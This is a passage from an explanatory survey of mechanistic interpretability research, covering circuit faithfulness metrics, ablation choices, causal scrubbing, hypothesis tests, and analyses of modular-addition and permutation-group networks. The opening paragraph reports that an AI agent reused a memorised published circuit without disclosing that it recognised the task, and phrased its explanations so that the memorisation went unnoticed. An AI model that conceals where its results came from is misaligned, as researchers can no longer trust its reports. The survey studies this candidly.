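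Claude also already knew the indirect object circuit. Without running any experiments, it could list the classes of heads, their functions and many of the head numbers, although it wrongly included 1.4 and 2.2 among the duplicate token heads. During the analysis, it never said that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect memorisation.

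Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on memory by mixing its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy fell substantially once the shuffled share exceeded 70%, so memory alone can't explain its performance. Accuracy hardly changed at lower shares, which could mean that the agent was relying on memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

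They warn that agreeing with published explanations doesn't prove an agent can do this research, and propose a measure that needs no reference explanation. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They swap the query and key weights and, separately, the output and value weights, then use the resulting changes to score how well a grouping separates different kinds of heads, on a scale from −1 to 1. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the published classes score 0.21, the agent's groups average 0.03, and random groups score −0.28.

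On that task, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree better with the published classes, but there was almost no such relationship in Pythia-160M. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept. It tests only whether heads belong together, so an agent could group them perfectly and still describe their function wrongly.

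## Testing a proposed circuit, and why a high score is not proof

Papers that propose a circuit usually report a faithfulness score, which measures how closely the circuit reproduces the model's output when researchers overwrite everything outside it. Wang and colleagues based their score on the logit difference, while many studies use KL divergence, which is 0 when the circuit's output matches the model's exactly.

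*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identifies six choices that affect a circuit's faithfulness score. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model, whether to replace whole components or single connections, which values to insert, and at which token positions. They also choose whether to start from the clean or the corrupted prompt, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. No two of the seven published studies compared in the paper made the same six choices.

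A circuit's score can depend heavily on whether researchers test components or connections. Suppose a circuit includes the relay head only for its connection to the copying head. If researchers replace whole components outside the circuit, the relay head keeps its real output, and every later component in the circuit receives it. If they replace individual connections instead, only the copying head receives that output. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components raised its accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, compared with keeping only the circuit's own connections. Researchers who publish a list of connections but test whole components may therefore report the score of a much larger circuit.

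The same kind of score guides automated searches. ACDC, one of the most widely used methods, starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. It replaces the signal on one connection at a time and permanently removes the connection if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster because it estimates these effects from gradients, and its variant EAP-IG combines gradients from several points between the two inputs. Edge-SP learns a mask that removes as many connections as possible while keeping the KL divergence low. A flaw in the score can therefore lead a search to the wrong circuit, as well as make a finished circuit look better than it is.

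### One circuit under several ablations

Miller and colleagues retested the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues had replaced whole heads with averages at every position where the circuit doesn't use them, and reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference. When Miller and colleagues replaced connections instead of whole heads, the median recovery rose well above 100%. Replacing heads at all positions lowered the score, and so did using values from another prompt instead of averages.

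A score above 100% means that the circuit favors "Mary" more strongly than the model does, so it isn't better than a score of 100%. This presumably happens because the test cut connections that normally weaken the preference. Miller and colleagues find this score concerning because this version of the test best matches the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who specified their circuit by connections and positions.

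A circuit's score also depends on whether you average the logit differences before calculating a percentage or calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives substantially higher scores for their circuit too. The percentage for a prompt can become enormous when the model's logit difference is close to zero, and their circuit scored tens of thousands of percent on a few prompts.

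The score also varied between prompts under a single method. The circuit did consistently better when the repeated name came first, as in "When John and Mary …, John gave", than on prompts in the order of the running example. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to about 50 percentage points. An average close to 100% can therefore hide scores above 100% on some prompts and below it on others, which is why Miller and colleagues recommend also reporting the worst cases.

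Resampling, which inserts values from another prompt, can do more than remove information. One published circuit covers how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. The replacement values always came from an athlete in a different sport, so they pointed to a wrong answer, and the circuit's accuracy was 0%. Guessing would have given 33%. (The researchers who proposed this circuit only wanted to find where the recall happens, so the result doesn't refute them.)

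Miller and colleagues also studied small transformers whose weights come from a compiled program, so the correct circuit should be beyond dispute. One of these models outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". In this model, a connection from the input to an attention head carries only the positions of the tokens. Resampling replaces the connection's value with its value on another prompt, where the positions are the same, so the information stays intact and the circuit does not have to include the connection. But if the value is replaced with zeros, the information is lost, and the circuit has to include it.

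An earlier benchmark treated the circuit based on zero ablation as correct but searched for it with resampling, and three search methods failed to recover it fully. When Miller and colleagues treated the resampling-based circuit as correct instead, all three recovered it perfectly. They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation also tests how the indirect object circuit determines that a name should come next, which replacing activations with averages over similar prompts does not test because the averages preserve that information.

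This explains why the choice between zeros and averages should change the score. But it doesn't explain the effect of averaging in a different order or over a larger set of prompts, which also raised the score, because those choices don't change the task.

### Ranking circuits of the same size

A score could be unreliable in absolute terms and still rank better circuits above worse ones. Geng and colleagues tested this using pairs of circuits of the same size, so that neither had an advantage from being larger.

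Geng and colleagues scored each circuit by KL divergence on 100 prompts, then measured how often its answer matched the intact model's, mistakes included, on 100 other prompts. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the better score agrees with the model less often. Four of their tasks have published circuits: identifying indirect objects, completing Python documentation, predicting acronyms, and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", and they instead counted how often the circuit chose a later year, whatever the model's answer was. Ten other tasks used small models with known circuits.

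In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced anywhere from one component to three quarters of each published circuit with components from outside it, without using a search. They then compared the altered circuits with each other. With resampling, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the four tasks. On Greater-Than, the rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4% when they scored the same circuits with zeros, about as bad as random guessing. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the better score was on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate.

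Zeros aren't always the worst replacement values, though. When Geng and colleagues compared the published indirect object circuit with altered versions of it, using averages misranked 33.9% of pairs, while using zeros misranked only 3.9%.

They then ran each search method 30 times per task and compared the circuits it found with one another. The table covers the four tasks with published circuits. The loss is the average difference in agreement within the misranked pairs, in percentage points.

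| Search method | Misranked with resampling | Loss | Misranked with zeros | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 42.9% | 11.75 |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 44.1% | 4.07 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 39.9% | 1.40 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 37.6% | 1.44 |

So with resampling, the higher-scoring of two circuits that a search had found was often the worse one, but usually not by much. With 100 test prompts, a one-point gap is about one prompt, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

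We should also expect some disagreement because KL divergence and agreement measure different things. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. A circuit that gives 0.49 and 0.51 has a KL divergence of less than 0.001 but the wrong answer. One that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a KL divergence of about 0.5 and the right answer. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this, and found similar overall rates of misranking with the logit difference and with a difference in probabilities. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between circuits from the searches, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher, although the loss was at least five points in only 144.

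A more serious weakness is that they also measured agreement under resampling. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% therefore shows that zero ablation and resampling rank the Greater-Than circuits very differently, but not that resampling ranks them correctly. This objection applies less to the resampling results, because their score and agreement come from the same kind of ablation. But as Geng and colleagues point out, neither measure shows whether a circuit is the mechanism the model uses.

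They attribute the misranking to context distortion, their term for a circuit's components receiving inputs unlike those in a normal run. To test this, they selected from the searches 100 pairs of circuits that the score had misranked on both sets of prompts, with a loss of at least half a point. They then gave both circuits in each pair some of the intact model's signals on connections outside the circuits. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections on the first set of prompts and checked the successful ones on the second.

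For 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough, typically 17 connections in total. Resampling was used for 50 of the selected pairs, and 49 of those were among the 96, so values from real prompts can also distort the context.

This is good evidence that the ranking depends on the signals around the circuit, but weaker evidence that distorted signals caused the original mistake. The average loss in these pairs was only 3.4 points, and some reversals would be likely anyway in 50 attempts at changing the context of two similar circuits. The restored signals may also contain part of the answer. It would help to compare how often the same procedure overturns a correct ranking.

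### Causal scrubbing

A faithfulness score tests which components belong to a circuit, but not what they do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method that tests both. The researcher hypothesizes what information each component carries, then replaces the component's output with its output on another input for which that information should be the same. If a component only registers whether a number is even, its output on 8 should work just as well in a run on 4. Components outside the hypothesized circuit can have their outputs replaced with those from any input.

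In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe causal scrubbing as a test of what information each part of a model contains and how the model combines it. The full test treats every path from input to output separately, so one component can receive different replacements on different paths. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the full test impractical.

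Wang and colleagues' patches on the relay heads are close to a small version of causal scrubbing. If the relay signal carried only the name to avoid, changing only the place should leave the logit difference unchanged. Likewise, changing only the name should have no effect if the signal carried only the place. Both patches changed the logit difference, so both hypotheses fail, although changing only the name lowered it by only about 31%. An ordinary faithfulness test couldn't distinguish the two hypotheses because both involve the same heads.

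Causal scrubbing can miss a false hypothesis in several ways, one of which is cancellation. If the replacements raise the model's performance on half the prompts and lower it equally on the other half, the average stays the same and the false hypothesis passes. Comparing the results prompt by prompt exposes the cancellation.

The test also can't check how a component of the hypothesis works internally. If the hypothesis treats a whole sorting procedure as one step, the test can't show whether the model uses quicksort or merge sort. A hypothesis that divides the procedure into smaller steps can fail if the model uses different ones. Vague hypotheses are therefore less likely to fail, and in the extreme case, a hypothesis that treats the whole model as a single step passes without explaining anything.

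The scale of the score can also mislead. Redwood Research applied the method to a small model that checks whether brackets are balanced, and one explanation recovered 72% of the model's performance. But the loss with the replacements in place was 1.22, worse than the 0.57 from always predicting the same fixed probability. The explanation may still capture something real, but 72% on this scale doesn't mean that most answers were right.

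### Statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with tests that a circuit can pass or fail. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** The circuit and the model should outperform each other about equally often. The probability that the circuit does better on a random prompt has to be within 0.1 of one half.
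- **Independence:** Without the circuit, the rest of the model should perform no better on prompts that the full model finds easy than on others. More exactly, the two performances should be statistically independent.
- **Minimality:** Removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of irrelevant connections, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and remove one of the new connections at a time. Each of the circuit's own connections should have a larger effect than 90% of these.

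| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Every head in the indirect object circuit had passed Wang and colleagues' test of minimality, but a change as small as 1% of the model's logit difference was enough to pass. Shi and colleagues tested connections rather than heads and compared them with a baseline. They could remove about 20% of this circuit's connections, and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit, with little change in faithfulness.

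Even so, the circuits are far from arbitrary. In a more lenient test, the two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. A random circuit of that size will often lack something essential, so the result is less surprising than it sounds, but it does rule out luck as the reason the published circuits scored well.

Removing the indirect object circuit or the Greater-Than circuit damaged the model more than removing everything did when the replacement values came from matched prompts. This is probably because replacing everything produces a coherent run on the other prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes two runs. The effect disappeared when the replacement values were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

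Passing the ideal tests is also weaker evidence than failing them. A circuit passes equivalence or independence if the data don't show a clear violation, so a test with fewer prompts is easier to pass. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass. The equivalence test ignores the size of the differences between circuit and model. A circuit whose logit difference is 3 above the model's on half the prompts and 3 below it on the rest would pass, while one whose logit difference is always 0.01 below the model's would fail.

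In 2025, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a shared standard for comparing search methods. It evaluates how well methods locate circuits and, separately, how well they locate the variables of a proposed algorithm inside a model. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a version of EAP-IG has the best average result for circuits on MIB, with other gradient-based methods close behind. A common protocol removes differences in how laboratories ablate. But if the protocol relies on a faithfulness score, the top-ranked method is the one whose circuits do best on that score. The score's reliability may also depend on the tasks. When Geng and colleagues scored circuits from EAP-IG with resampling, they found the highest misranking rate of the four methods on the tasks with published circuits, but the lowest, 2.5%, on the ten small models with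 known circuits.

Another kind of test repeats the whole analysis on networks that can't have learned the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which a brain scan of a dead salmon seemed to show responses to pictures of people. It recommends applying the same method to copies of the model with random weights and calculating

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

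With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The study ran this test on probes that read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they were not statistically distinguishable from probes on randomised copies at any layer. A circuit search can use the same formula, with faithfulness as the score.

### Two minimal circuits with perfect scores

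A circuit that gets a perfect score under a suitable ablation and has no unnecessary parts still might not be the only such circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves this with a small system. The input X is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Two components copy it, so A = X and B = X, and the output is Y = A OR B. To test a circuit, we set every component outside it to 0.

If the circuit contains only A, then B is 0 and the output is A, which equals X. The full system also outputs X, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. The same argument works for B. Neither circuit can be smaller, because the empty circuit always outputs 0 and is wrong whenever X is 1. So there are two minimal circuits with perfect scores. We can't use simplicity to choose between them either, because exchanging A and B leaves the system unchanged.

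Further interventions can distinguish the circuits. We set a component to a fixed value in the full system, and also in the circuit if it contains that component. The table shows how often each circuit's output is then wrong.

| Circuit | No intervention | A set to 1 | B set to 1 | A set to 0 | B set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 0 | 1 − p | p | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 − p | 0 | 0 | p |
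| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty | p | 1 | 1 | p | p |

Setting A to 1 makes the full system output 1 whatever the input. The circuit with only B doesn't contain A, so it still outputs X, which is wrong when X is 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both components. Setting a component to 0 also works. This is in effect Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which removes the same parts from the circuit and from the model.

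A search like ACDC would miss one of the two components. If it tests A first, removing A changes nothing because B still works, so it drops A. Removing B would then break the output, so it keeps B. If it tested B first, it would keep A instead. Without the extra interventions, a researcher should report that either path is enough, rather than present one as the circuit.

In this system, we knew from the start which interventions would help. In a language model, a redundant path may be active only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that reveal it is an open problem. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small only because they removed all three name movers together.

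### When different circuits share a mechanism

The two circuits in the OR system don't really conflict, because each is half of the same mechanism. Méloux and colleagues' tiny XOR network is harder to explain because it has dozens of perfect subgraphs, each with hundreds of possible interpretations. Many of these explanations contradict each other, so combining them doesn't produce a larger correct one. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, many incompatible circuits remain even if we keep only those that are both faithful and minimal.

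The 75 copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in Pythia models look more like the OR system. They ran the search three times for each model and each set of words. The circuits differed even when the words came from the same frequency band, so differences between bands were partly noise. Swapping internal states between bands showed that they were interchangeable, and connections from one band helped on the others. The consistently larger circuits for rare words therefore don't establish that rare words need a special mechanism.

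Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. When several connections can do the same job, ACDC has to keep some and drop others, and small differences between the inputs can change which ones it keeps. In a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, the circuits again differed between bands but transferred broadly.

The evidence for this milder reading is limited. The transfer test could miss a circuit's advantage on its own band if that advantage was smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. The circuits also consist of connections between whole components, so two mechanisms that use the same heads in different ways could look identical. And the XOR results come from networks small enough to search exhaustively, while Pythia is too large for that. We therefore can't tell whether larger models have fewer conflicting explanations or whether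 the searches find only the compatible ones.

Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest running a search several times and keeping the connections that most runs find. This gives a more stable circuit, but a majority vote can discard redundant paths. If half the runs on the OR system returned A and the other half B, neither would have a majority, and the combined circuit would be empty. It is safer to also look at connections that appear in only some runs and check whether one takes over when another is removed.

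## What a complete reconstruction must contain: evidence from small models

Researchers study networks small enough to analyze completely to find out what a full explanation of a network would need to contain. They usually train these networks on a single mathematical task for which they can list every input and its correct answer.

The following list doesn't come from any one paper. It combines requirements that different groups of researchers have applied to their own or each other's explanations. A complete reconstruction should include:

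1. the variables the network represents, and the form in which it represents them
2. how the weights compute each variable, including why each head attends where it does
3. the range of inputs for which the explanation holds
4. a bound on how much the omitted parts could change the output
5. correct predictions for new inputs and new interventions, including the network's mistakes
6. evidence that rules out other explanations of the same behaviour

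The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small is far from a complete reconstruction. It leaves out the MLPs, for example, and rarely reproduces the model's errors.

### Modular addition on a circle

Addition modulo 113 starts again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on this task, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The networks first memorised the training pairs and only much later learned to add the others, a delay known as grokking.

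Nanda and colleagues claim that the trained network turns each number into an angle. It picks a few whole numbers k, called frequencies, and sets w = 2πk/113. The embedding represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b likewise. The attention heads and the MLP then combine them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, the output weights compute

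cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This is 1 when c is the right answer and lower otherwise. The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers stored in the weights, so this last step only needs a weighted sum.

On a clock face with 12 numbers and k = 1, each step is 30°. To add 7 and 9, the network starts from 210° and 270°. The cosines are −0.87 and 0, and the sines are −0.5 and −1. The first identity gives −0.5 and the second gives 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 120°, so the answer is 4. The answer 4 scores 1, while 3 and 5 each score 0.87. If the network adds the scores from a second frequency, k = 5, the answer 4 gets a total of 2 and no other answer gets more than 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five frequencies.

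Some of the evidence comes directly from the weights. The matrix that maps the MLP's neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of ten patterns, cos(wc) and sin(wc) for the five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Each pattern is weighted by a particular combination of neuron activations, and a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explains 93% to 98% of that combination's variance.

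Ablations support the same conclusion. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

Removing everything except the five frequencies improves the network's performance, which confirms that those frequencies perform the addition. It also means that the clean algorithm adds slightly better than the full network, because it leaves out something that makes the network worse. The loss was already tiny, so the missing part hardly matters for accuracy, but an explanation that has to predict the network's errors would need to include it.

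The account of the neurons is also approximate. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Replacing these neurons' activations with the formulas' values raised the loss by only 3%, but the other 79 neurons kept their real activations in that test.

A larger gap is how the network performs the multiplication in the identities. Attention can multiply, because a head's output is an attention weight times a value, and one can depend on a while the other depends on b. Two of the network's four heads do compute approximate products this way. A ReLU neuron, however, only adds its inputs and sets negative sums to zero. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed that the right products appear in the MLP, but not how the neurons produce them.

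### Two algorithms for the same sum

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59. One kind was a standard transformer. In the other, they held the attention weights constant, so its heads couldn't multiply. Both kinds usually learned to place the numbers on circles, but they then computed the sum differently.

The standard transformer uses the algorithm above, which they call the clock. The network with constant attention takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead. On a clock face, the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8. So does the midpoint of 6 and 10, which also add up to 4, and the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies on the same line on the other side of the centre. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on this line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is nearest to. The regions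 around the lines look like slices, hence the name pizza. For one frequency, the two algorithms give answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.87 for 7 and 9. The distance is 0 for opposite numbers, so a single circle can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8.

Both algorithms use circles in the embeddings, but other tests distinguish them. Because the pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two embeddings, a small change to either one has the same effect on the output. The effects of changing each embedding had a similarity of 99% in the network with constant attention, compared with 33% in the standard transformer. The score of the right answer also varied strongly with a − b in the network with constant attention, but not in the standard transformer.

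Zhong and colleagues then kept one circle at a time in that network. The pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the logits, but the clock formula, which is wrong for this network, still explained about 75%. A high percentage of explained variance is therefore hard to interpret without a rival formula for comparison. The pizza formula also predicted the network's mistakes. With one circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b.

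The same network shows why a list of represented variables isn't enough. Its embeddings contain six circles. Three of them give 99.7% accuracy on their own, while the other three give 16.7% on their own and contribute little to the final answer. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these last three are left over from an earlier stage of training.

To describe what the MLP does, Zhong and colleagues tried every input, which gives a correct table but no shorter explanation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* instead treats the MLP as performing numerical integration, in which a sum over many neurons approximates an integral. A simplified calculation shows how this can work. Give each neuron an angle φ and let it compute

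ReLU(cos(wa − φ) + cos(wb − φ))

The sum inside equals 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 − φ). Suppose each neuron multiplies its output by a fixed weight, cos(wc − 2φ), and adds the result to the score of c. If the neurons' angles are spread evenly around the circle, the total approaches a constant times the pizza formula. No neuron multiplies one input by the other. For a given number of neurons, one can calculate how much the total differs from the exact integral.

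Some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained used neither algorithm, and small changes to the architecture or the starting weights could change which one appeared. Explaining one network therefore doesn't yet explain how networks in general do modular addition. Even the explanation of the clock was incomplete. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the right answer's score varied with a + b, which the formula doesn't predict.

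### Three explanations of the same networks

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another is the set of all 120 ways to rearrange five cards, which mathematicians call S5. Researchers have trained small networks to take two rearrangements, x and y, and output the single rearrangement xy that has the same effect as doing both. For each possible answer z, the network computes

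score(z) = bias(z) + Σ u(z) · ReLU(l(x) + r(y)), summed over neurons

where l, r and u are numbers that each neuron has learned for every rearrangement.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that these networks multiply matrices. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(x) to every rearrangement x so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). According to this explanation, the embeddings store the matrices, the ReLU layer multiplies them, and the output layer compares the product with each answer z by calculating the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ undoes z. The trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, is largest here when z = xy.

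Chughtai and colleagues supported this with the same kinds of evidence as in modular addition. Traces from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The embeddings used only 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, exactly the number the two representations need. They reported extracting the product matrices from the neurons. Ablations damaged the network only when they removed parts that the explanation uses. But the researchers didn't work out how the ReLU neurons would multiply matrices.

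Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that almost every neuron gives the same value to all rearrangements within certain families, called cosets. For example, one coset contains every rearrangement that moves the first card to the second place.

Suppose a neuron tracks whether the first card ends up in fifth place. It assigns the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. If the first rearrangement moves the card to second place, the neuron receives 2. If the second rearrangement then moves the card in second place to fifth, the neuron receives −2. The sum is 0, and the first card ends up fifth. If the second rearrangement instead moves the card in fourth place to fifth, the neuron receives 2. The sum is then 4, so the neuron fires and counts against every answer that puts the first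 card fifth. Another neuron with the signs reversed fires when the sum is negative. With a pair of neurons like this for each of the 25 combinations of starting and final places, the network can identify the whole rearrangement.

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fits this explanation too. The traces match the logits because they rise with the number of cosets that two rearrangements share. Ablations can't decide between the explanations, because the same weights matter in both. Stander and colleagues found no sign of stored or multiplied matrices, except for the simplest representation, which only records whether a rearrangement is even or odd.

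They also tested predictions of their own on 128 networks. Changing the sign of both inputs to the neurons made no difference, but changing only one reduced accuracy to 0%. They also replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which lets each neuron respond to negative sums as well. This kept accuracy at 100% and reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, a result the matrix explanation gave no reason to expect.

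These interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but their results supported it only weakly. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated them on a network for which they knew the explanation couldn't hold, and the results went in the same direction. (This is a different Wu from the one who replied to Makelov and colleagues.)

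Wu and colleagues concluded that both groups had described single neurons correctly but hadn't shown how the neurons work together. The coset explanation, for example, allows many values for the output weights and doesn't cover the bias.

They found that the representation's matrices shuffle a finite set of vectors. In the main S5 example there are five, evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions, and every rearrangement of the cards swaps these vectors among themselves. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of them, b and b′, and all neurons share another vector, a. Up to scale, the circuit computes

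score(z) = −Σ b · ρ(z)b′ · ReLU(b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′), summed over all pairs

By relabelling the vectors, one can rewrite this as

score(z) = −Σ b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ · ReLU(a · (b − b′))

When z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the identity, so its matrix drops out. The pairs with b = b′ would then give the largest penalties, but the ReLU is 0 for those pairs. A wrong answer rearranges the vectors, so it incurs large penalties that the right answer avoids. The score depends only on how z differs from the right answer, so the right answer wins by the same margin for every x and y.

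This explains why the neurons show both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern. It also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S5 much more often than another of the same size, which neither of the earlier papers had explained. The first has a set of five vectors and needs at least 25 neurons, while the second has a set of ten and needs at least 100.

The part that tracks even and odd rearrangements is small enough to trace weight by weight. Let ρ be 1 for an even rearrangement and −1 for an odd one. The circuit has two neurons and a bias:

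score(z) = ρ(z) − ρ(z) · ReLU(ρ(x) − ρ(y)) − ρ(z) · ReLU(ρ(y) − ρ(x))

If x and y are both even or both odd, both neurons output 0 and the score is ρ(z), which correctly favours even answers. If one is even and the other odd, one neuron outputs 2 and the score becomes ρ(z) − 2ρ(z) = −ρ(z), which correctly favours odd answers. Without the bias, the circuit would score even and odd answers equally in the first case.

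### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues checked their explanation using compact proofs, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). In this method, a program uses an explanation of a network to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The program must be correct whatever explanation it receives, so a false explanation makes the guarantee weak but still true.

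Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy without any explanation, but this quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer. A good explanation should require much less computation while keeping the accuracy it guarantees close to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a test of accuracy and simplicity together.

Gross and colleagues tried the method on 151 transformers with one layer, one head and no MLP, which had learned to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4, so with the numbers 12, 10, 10 and 10, the 12 gets about 80%.

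There are about 16.8 million possible sequences. Gross and colleagues proved that the network is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, which contain only the original's largest number, its last number and at most one of its other numbers. Checking these simpler sequences takes about four million times less computation than checking every sequence. Proofs that need even less computation use more of the explanation, such as the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

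| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use how attention grows with size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention weights and the path around the head | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same approximations with cruder error bounds | 4 million | 0.0003% |

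The guarantee falls because a proof has to assume the worst values that the unexplained parts of the network could take, whereas an ablation might replace them with averages. Suppose the explained part puts the right answer ahead by 3. If the rest can reduce that lead by at most 2, the answer is certain to be right. But if the rest could reduce it by 4, the proof has to count the answer as wrong, even if the network gets it right.

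Worst-case errors also add up across components. Suppose the effects of two components always cancel, so that when either one adds 5, the other subtracts 5. A proof that bounds each component separately has to allow for −5 from both, or −10 in total. In these transformers, approximating the whole attention matrix left only a small error, but approximating each of the matrices that make it up gave an error bound so large that the guarantee was useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice, which would be a serious obstacle to proofs about deeper networks.

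A weak guarantee can still help show where an explanation falls short. The researchers couldn't find a computationally efficient way to bound the copying step without multiplying out its matrices, and they think this is partly because they don't understand how the weights do the copying. For proofs that approximated the attention matrix, the guarantee was also tighter in networks whose matrix fitted the approximation better.

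For S5, Wu and colleagues used each explanation to build an idealised network. They calculated the margin by which it scores the right answer above the others, then bounded how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. The coset explanation gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0% for all 100 networks. Their own explanation gave an average of 50.4%, with close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. Computing this guarantee took about a third of the time needed to run every input.

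Many of the networks where the proof failed work differently. In some, the vector a isn't the same for all neurons, and in others some pairs of vectors are missing. In the 55% of networks without either problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%. Wu and colleagues looked for these problems in the networks where the proof had failed, so this average is high partly because it leaves out failures. But all 100 networks showed both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern, so the earlier tests would have suggested that the researchers understood all of them.

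The proofs strongly support the new explanation in about half the networks. They are weaker evidence against the coset explanation, because Wu and colleagues may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when turning it into a proof. A bound on accuracy also reveals little about which wrong answers a network gives, and a different explanation might produce an equally good bound.

### Guarantees for circuits

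Other researchers have tried to prove that a circuit matches its network. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Hadad, Katz and Bassan point out that the usual tests check a circuit only on a finite sample of inputs and replacement values, so the circuit might no longer match the network after a small change to either.

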